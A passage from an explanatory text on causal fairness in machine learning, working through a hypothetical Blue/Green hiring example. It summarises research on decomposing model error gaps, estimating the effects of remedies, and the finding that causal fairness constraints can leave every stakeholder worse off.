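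The hiring company would face the same problem if "qualified" meant a good review from a manager and managers underrated Green employees. A model could predict the reviews perfectly and still reject Green applicants who would do the job well. Changing the outcome to a count of recorded conditions would also understate the needs of patients who rarely see doctors, if doctors diagnose fewer conditions in those patients. Predicting illness instead of cost directs extra help to sicker patients, but it doesn't fix the unequal access that made cost misleading.

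### Finding the variables behind an error gap

A company that suspects its features still has to decide which ones to investigate. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, offer a method for cases where a model works well in one population and badly in another. It divides the features into baseline facts W, such as age and sex, and other features Z, such as diagnoses. It then replaces the first population with the second in three steps:

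1. Change the mix of baseline facts.
2. Change how common the other features are among people with the same baseline facts.
3. Change how likely the outcome is among people with the same features.

The change in error at each step gives one part of the total:

Λ = Λ_W + Λ_Z + Λ_Y.

In the aptitude test example, accuracy is 90% for Blue applicants and 66% for Green ones. The same share of each group passes, so changing the features doesn't affect accuracy. The whole 24-point drop comes from the last step, because Blue applicants who pass have a 90% chance of being qualified, while Green applicants who pass have a 56% chance.

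A second stage breaks down the last two parts by variable. For each variable, the method estimates how well a shift in that variable alone would explain where accuracy changed, and gives the variable a share of the credit. The method doesn't need a full causal graph, and it provides confidence intervals.

Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the features, but nearly every feature differed between the two populations, so comparing averages would have given the hospital little guidance. The method singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-related or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Doctors at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its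 heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

The remedy depends on why such diagnoses differ. If the patients themselves differ, the hospital can retrain the model on a suitable mix of cases. If departments record the same condition differently, the hospital should change how they record it. The method narrows the possible causes but can't distinguish between these two.

In a second case, the accuracy of a model of public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. The relationship between features and insurance had changed, and income mattered most. Feng and colleagues could then revise the model for income and a few other variables instead of rebuilding it.

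Both cases compare patient populations or states, not protected groups. The same arithmetic applies to Blue and Green applicants, but the usual remedies may not help them. When the outcome part dominates, the standard advice is to collect more data from the second population and recalibrate. For the aptitude test, this would correct the estimated chances of being qualified but change no decisions, because Green applicants who pass would still be more likely than not to be qualified.

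### Estimating the effect of a remedy

The counterfactual analysis attributed Model 3's 10-point gap to the certificate. It estimated what would change if Green applicants had been Blue, not what would change if someone opened a certificate course in Green neighbourhoods.

Suppose such a course raised the share of Green applicants with the certificate from 40% to 50%. Model 3 would then select 45% of Green applicants, and the gap would fall to 5 points. But if Blue applicants also enrolled and their share rose from 60% to 70%, the gap would still be 10 points.

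The course might also change what the certificate indicates. If it teaches the skills the job requires, new holders will be as likely to be qualified as existing ones. If the certificate only identifies people who already had the skills, 20 of the 100 new Green holders would be qualified, and the share of qualified people among all Green holders would fall from 70% to 60%. The selection gap would narrow, but no more Green applicants would be able to do the job than before.

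The epidemiologists John Jackson and Tyler VanderWeele addressed this problem in 2018 in their work on choosing targets for interventions. They don't imagine changing anyone's race. They ask how much of a disparity would remain if an intervention gave the disadvantaged group the same distribution of some factor as the other group. In the hiring example with no confounders, the Green selection rate would become

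Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | G, w) · P(w | B),

where w is certificate status. For Model 1, this is 40%, as in the earlier calculation of the direct effect, so equal access to the certificate would halve the 20-point gap. The estimate assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both the certificate and selection, and that the intervention really does equalise the certificate. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* uses a related method, by VanderWeele and Robinson, to estimate how hypothetical interventions would change which grant proposals reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health discuss.

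A remedy can also fail because one group benefits less from it. *Can nutrition-sensitive agriculture interventions address intersectional inequalities in women's diets?* examines farming and nutrition programmes in Odisha, India. It separates inequality due to some women taking part less often from inequality due to their gaining less when they do, and also measures the two together. The same difference matters in hiring. The earlier variant of Model 1 selects 45% of Green applicants with the certificate and 20% of those without it. The certificate adds 25 percentage points to a Green applicant's chance of selection and 50 to a Blue applicant's, so equal access to it would reduce the 20-point gap only to 15 points.

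Software can help find such unequal effects. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Fariha and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches a dataset for subgroups in which some factor affects two groups differently. In a survey of technology workers, for example, it estimated that among White people aged 25 to 34, having six to eight years of coding experience raised pay by $44,000 for analysts but only $10,000 for back-end developers. The user has to supply the causal graph, and a search over many subgroups will turn up some large effects by chance, so the results are better treated as candidates for a trial than as findings.

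A trial gives the most direct evidence. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* sets out how to estimate each racial group's average outcome with and without an intervention. The effect on the gap is then

(G₁ − B₁) − (G₀ − B₀),

where 1 means with the intervention and 0 means without it. If the company funded the course in randomly chosen towns and found selection rates of 45% and 50% there, against 40% and 50% elsewhere, the effect would be (−5) − (−10) = 5 points in Green applicants' favour. The company should measure qualification and job performance in the same way.

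### When fairness constraints leave everyone worse off

Requiring software to satisfy a causal definition of fairness, instead of making these choices, can lead to worse results. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college with limited places, where decision-makers all want students to graduate but differ in how much they value racial diversity. They show that, under fairly general conditions, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness, counterfactual equalized odds or one of several related definitions is almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning there is another policy that every decision-maker would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the alternatives produced more graduates and a more diverse class.

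Counterfactual fairness can require a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance of selection. Suppose a rule uses only an applicant's group and certificate status, and anyone might have had either certificate status in the other group. To be fair to an applicant, the rule must make her chance equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group. If she is the kind of applicant with the highest chance, none of those people has a higher chance than she does, so the average can equal hers only if they all have exactly her chance. They then have the highest chance too, so the same reasoning applies to them, and everyone in her group must also have that chance.

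If this were true of everything the company knows about its applicants, it would have to fill its 800 places at random. It would hire about 400 Green and 400 Blue applicants, of whom 360 would be qualified. Alternatively, it could hire 410 Green applicants (the 300 whom Model 1 selects and 110 at random from the rest) and 390 of the Blue applicants whom Model 1 selects. About 577 of them would be qualified. Anyone who wants more qualified staff, more Green staff or both would prefer the second policy.

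The result requires decision-makers to agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. The value of admitting an applicant must also vary smoothly across the population, without large numbers of people tied at the same value. "Almost always" has a technical meaning, and the exceptions include a case that analysts often assume. If race changed everyone's test score by the same number of points, a college could satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery by setting cut-offs that differ by that number. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are unlikely in practice.

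Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar theorem for ordinary equalized odds, so the result is not a reason to prefer observed metrics to causal ones. Coston and colleagues' simulation showed that adjusting a score to equalise recorded error rates can also harm the people it is meant to help.

The theorem's most important limit is that it covers only stakeholders who care about nothing except how many students graduate and how diverse they are. It excludes anyone who thinks it wrong in itself to treat applicants differently by race, yet the policies that the covered stakeholders prefer generally use a different cut-off for each group. The company's better alternative to the lottery also treats applicants differently by group. It hires some Green applicants whom it would have rejected if they were Blue, so an American employer may not be free to adopt it.

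Silva answers critics in general by arguing that counterfactual fairness restricts predictions, not the decisions that people base on them. A college could rank applicants with a counterfactually fair predictor and then reserve places for students from particular backgrounds. This is a reasonable way to use the definition, but it concedes much of the critics' point, because the final decisions may no longer be counterfactually fair.

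*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts the result and proposes a different metric, which many of the best available policies can satisfy. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) gives a case in which every counterfactually fair policy seems intuitively unfair, and suggests examining the decision-maker's goals instead of restricting its decisions. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) considers fairness both in who receives a treatment and in the results. It proves that at most one policy can satisfy exact counterfactual versions of both, and often none can, which is a reason to balance the two instead of requiring both in full.

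Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and choose the policy with the best expected consequences, including its effect on diversity. This still requires estimating causal effects, but those of decisions rather than of race. The hiring company would estimate how many qualified people and how many Green applicants it would hire if it kept the certificate, replaced it or paid for the course. It would also have to decide how much to value each result, which Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge is hard.
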